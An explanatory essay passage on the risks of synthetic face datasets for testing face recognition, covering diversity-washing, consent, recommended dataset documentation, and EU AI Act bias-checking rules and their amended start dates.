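Whitney and Norman (2024) argue in *Real Risks of Fake Data* that synthetic faces allow *diversity-washing*, which means appearing to resolve a valid complaint about who is missing from a dataset without resolving it. One of the two researchers had used commercial software to generate faces for testing face recognition systems. With race set to "random", it returned mostly white faces. The set had equal numbers of men and women and looked varied at first glance, but the software lacked variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

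Whitney and Norman's other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which has 100,000 computer-made faces built from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women, so every Black man in the set is a variation on those 30 faces, with different hair, clothes and expressions that designers chose. They describe this as statistical diversity without representational diversity.

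Critics also object that synthetic data weakens consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies that collected data deceptively delete the models they trained on it. If a company trains on generated faces instead, it is harder to trace whose photographs the generator learned from, and those people lose whatever say they had in how their photographs are used.

The usual reply is that generation gives developers control that photographs don't. Smith, Farinha and colleagues list this among the advantages of synthetic images, and Korshunov and colleagues used it to request equal numbers of 56 kinds of face. A specific request and a count could have fixed the failure of the "random" setting for any group the software could draw. Control doesn't help with groups or traits that the developer fails to name or the generator never learned. When Doh and colleagues asked for Asian faces,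 they got only East Asian ones. An auditor can test for narrow variation by measuring coverage against real photographs of the group, but control over prompts doesn't address consent. Whitney and Norman themselves see a better use of that control, which is for the groups concerned to create the synthetic data that represents them.

So that others can check these points, the record for a synthetic dataset should state the generator and its version, the source of its training images, the prompts and settings, and the share of each group that each filter removed. It should also give the reference population, the error rates of the labelling tools, and the results of the trial classifier, along with the stopping rule and the date the developer set it.

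### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to check for bias. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems, which include many used in biometrics, hiring and education. Providers must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this duty but moved the rule about synthetic data from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, to which Article 10 refers.

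Under the rule, providers may process sensitive personal data to look for bias only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do the job effectively, and they must record why. Sensitive data includes racial origin and health but not gender or age, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A provider who wants to test a trial classifier on real photographs labelled by race therefore has to explain why generated ones wouldn't work. There are good grounds for using real photographs, because a synthetic test set shares the skews of the synthetic training set and Xu's results on generated faces did not carry over to photographs.

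The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 10 doesn't bind providers yet. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the amendment's recitals, the permission in Article 4a should apply earlier, so that providers can start looking for bias before the duty takes effect. Article 4a also extends the permission to developers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to check for bias.
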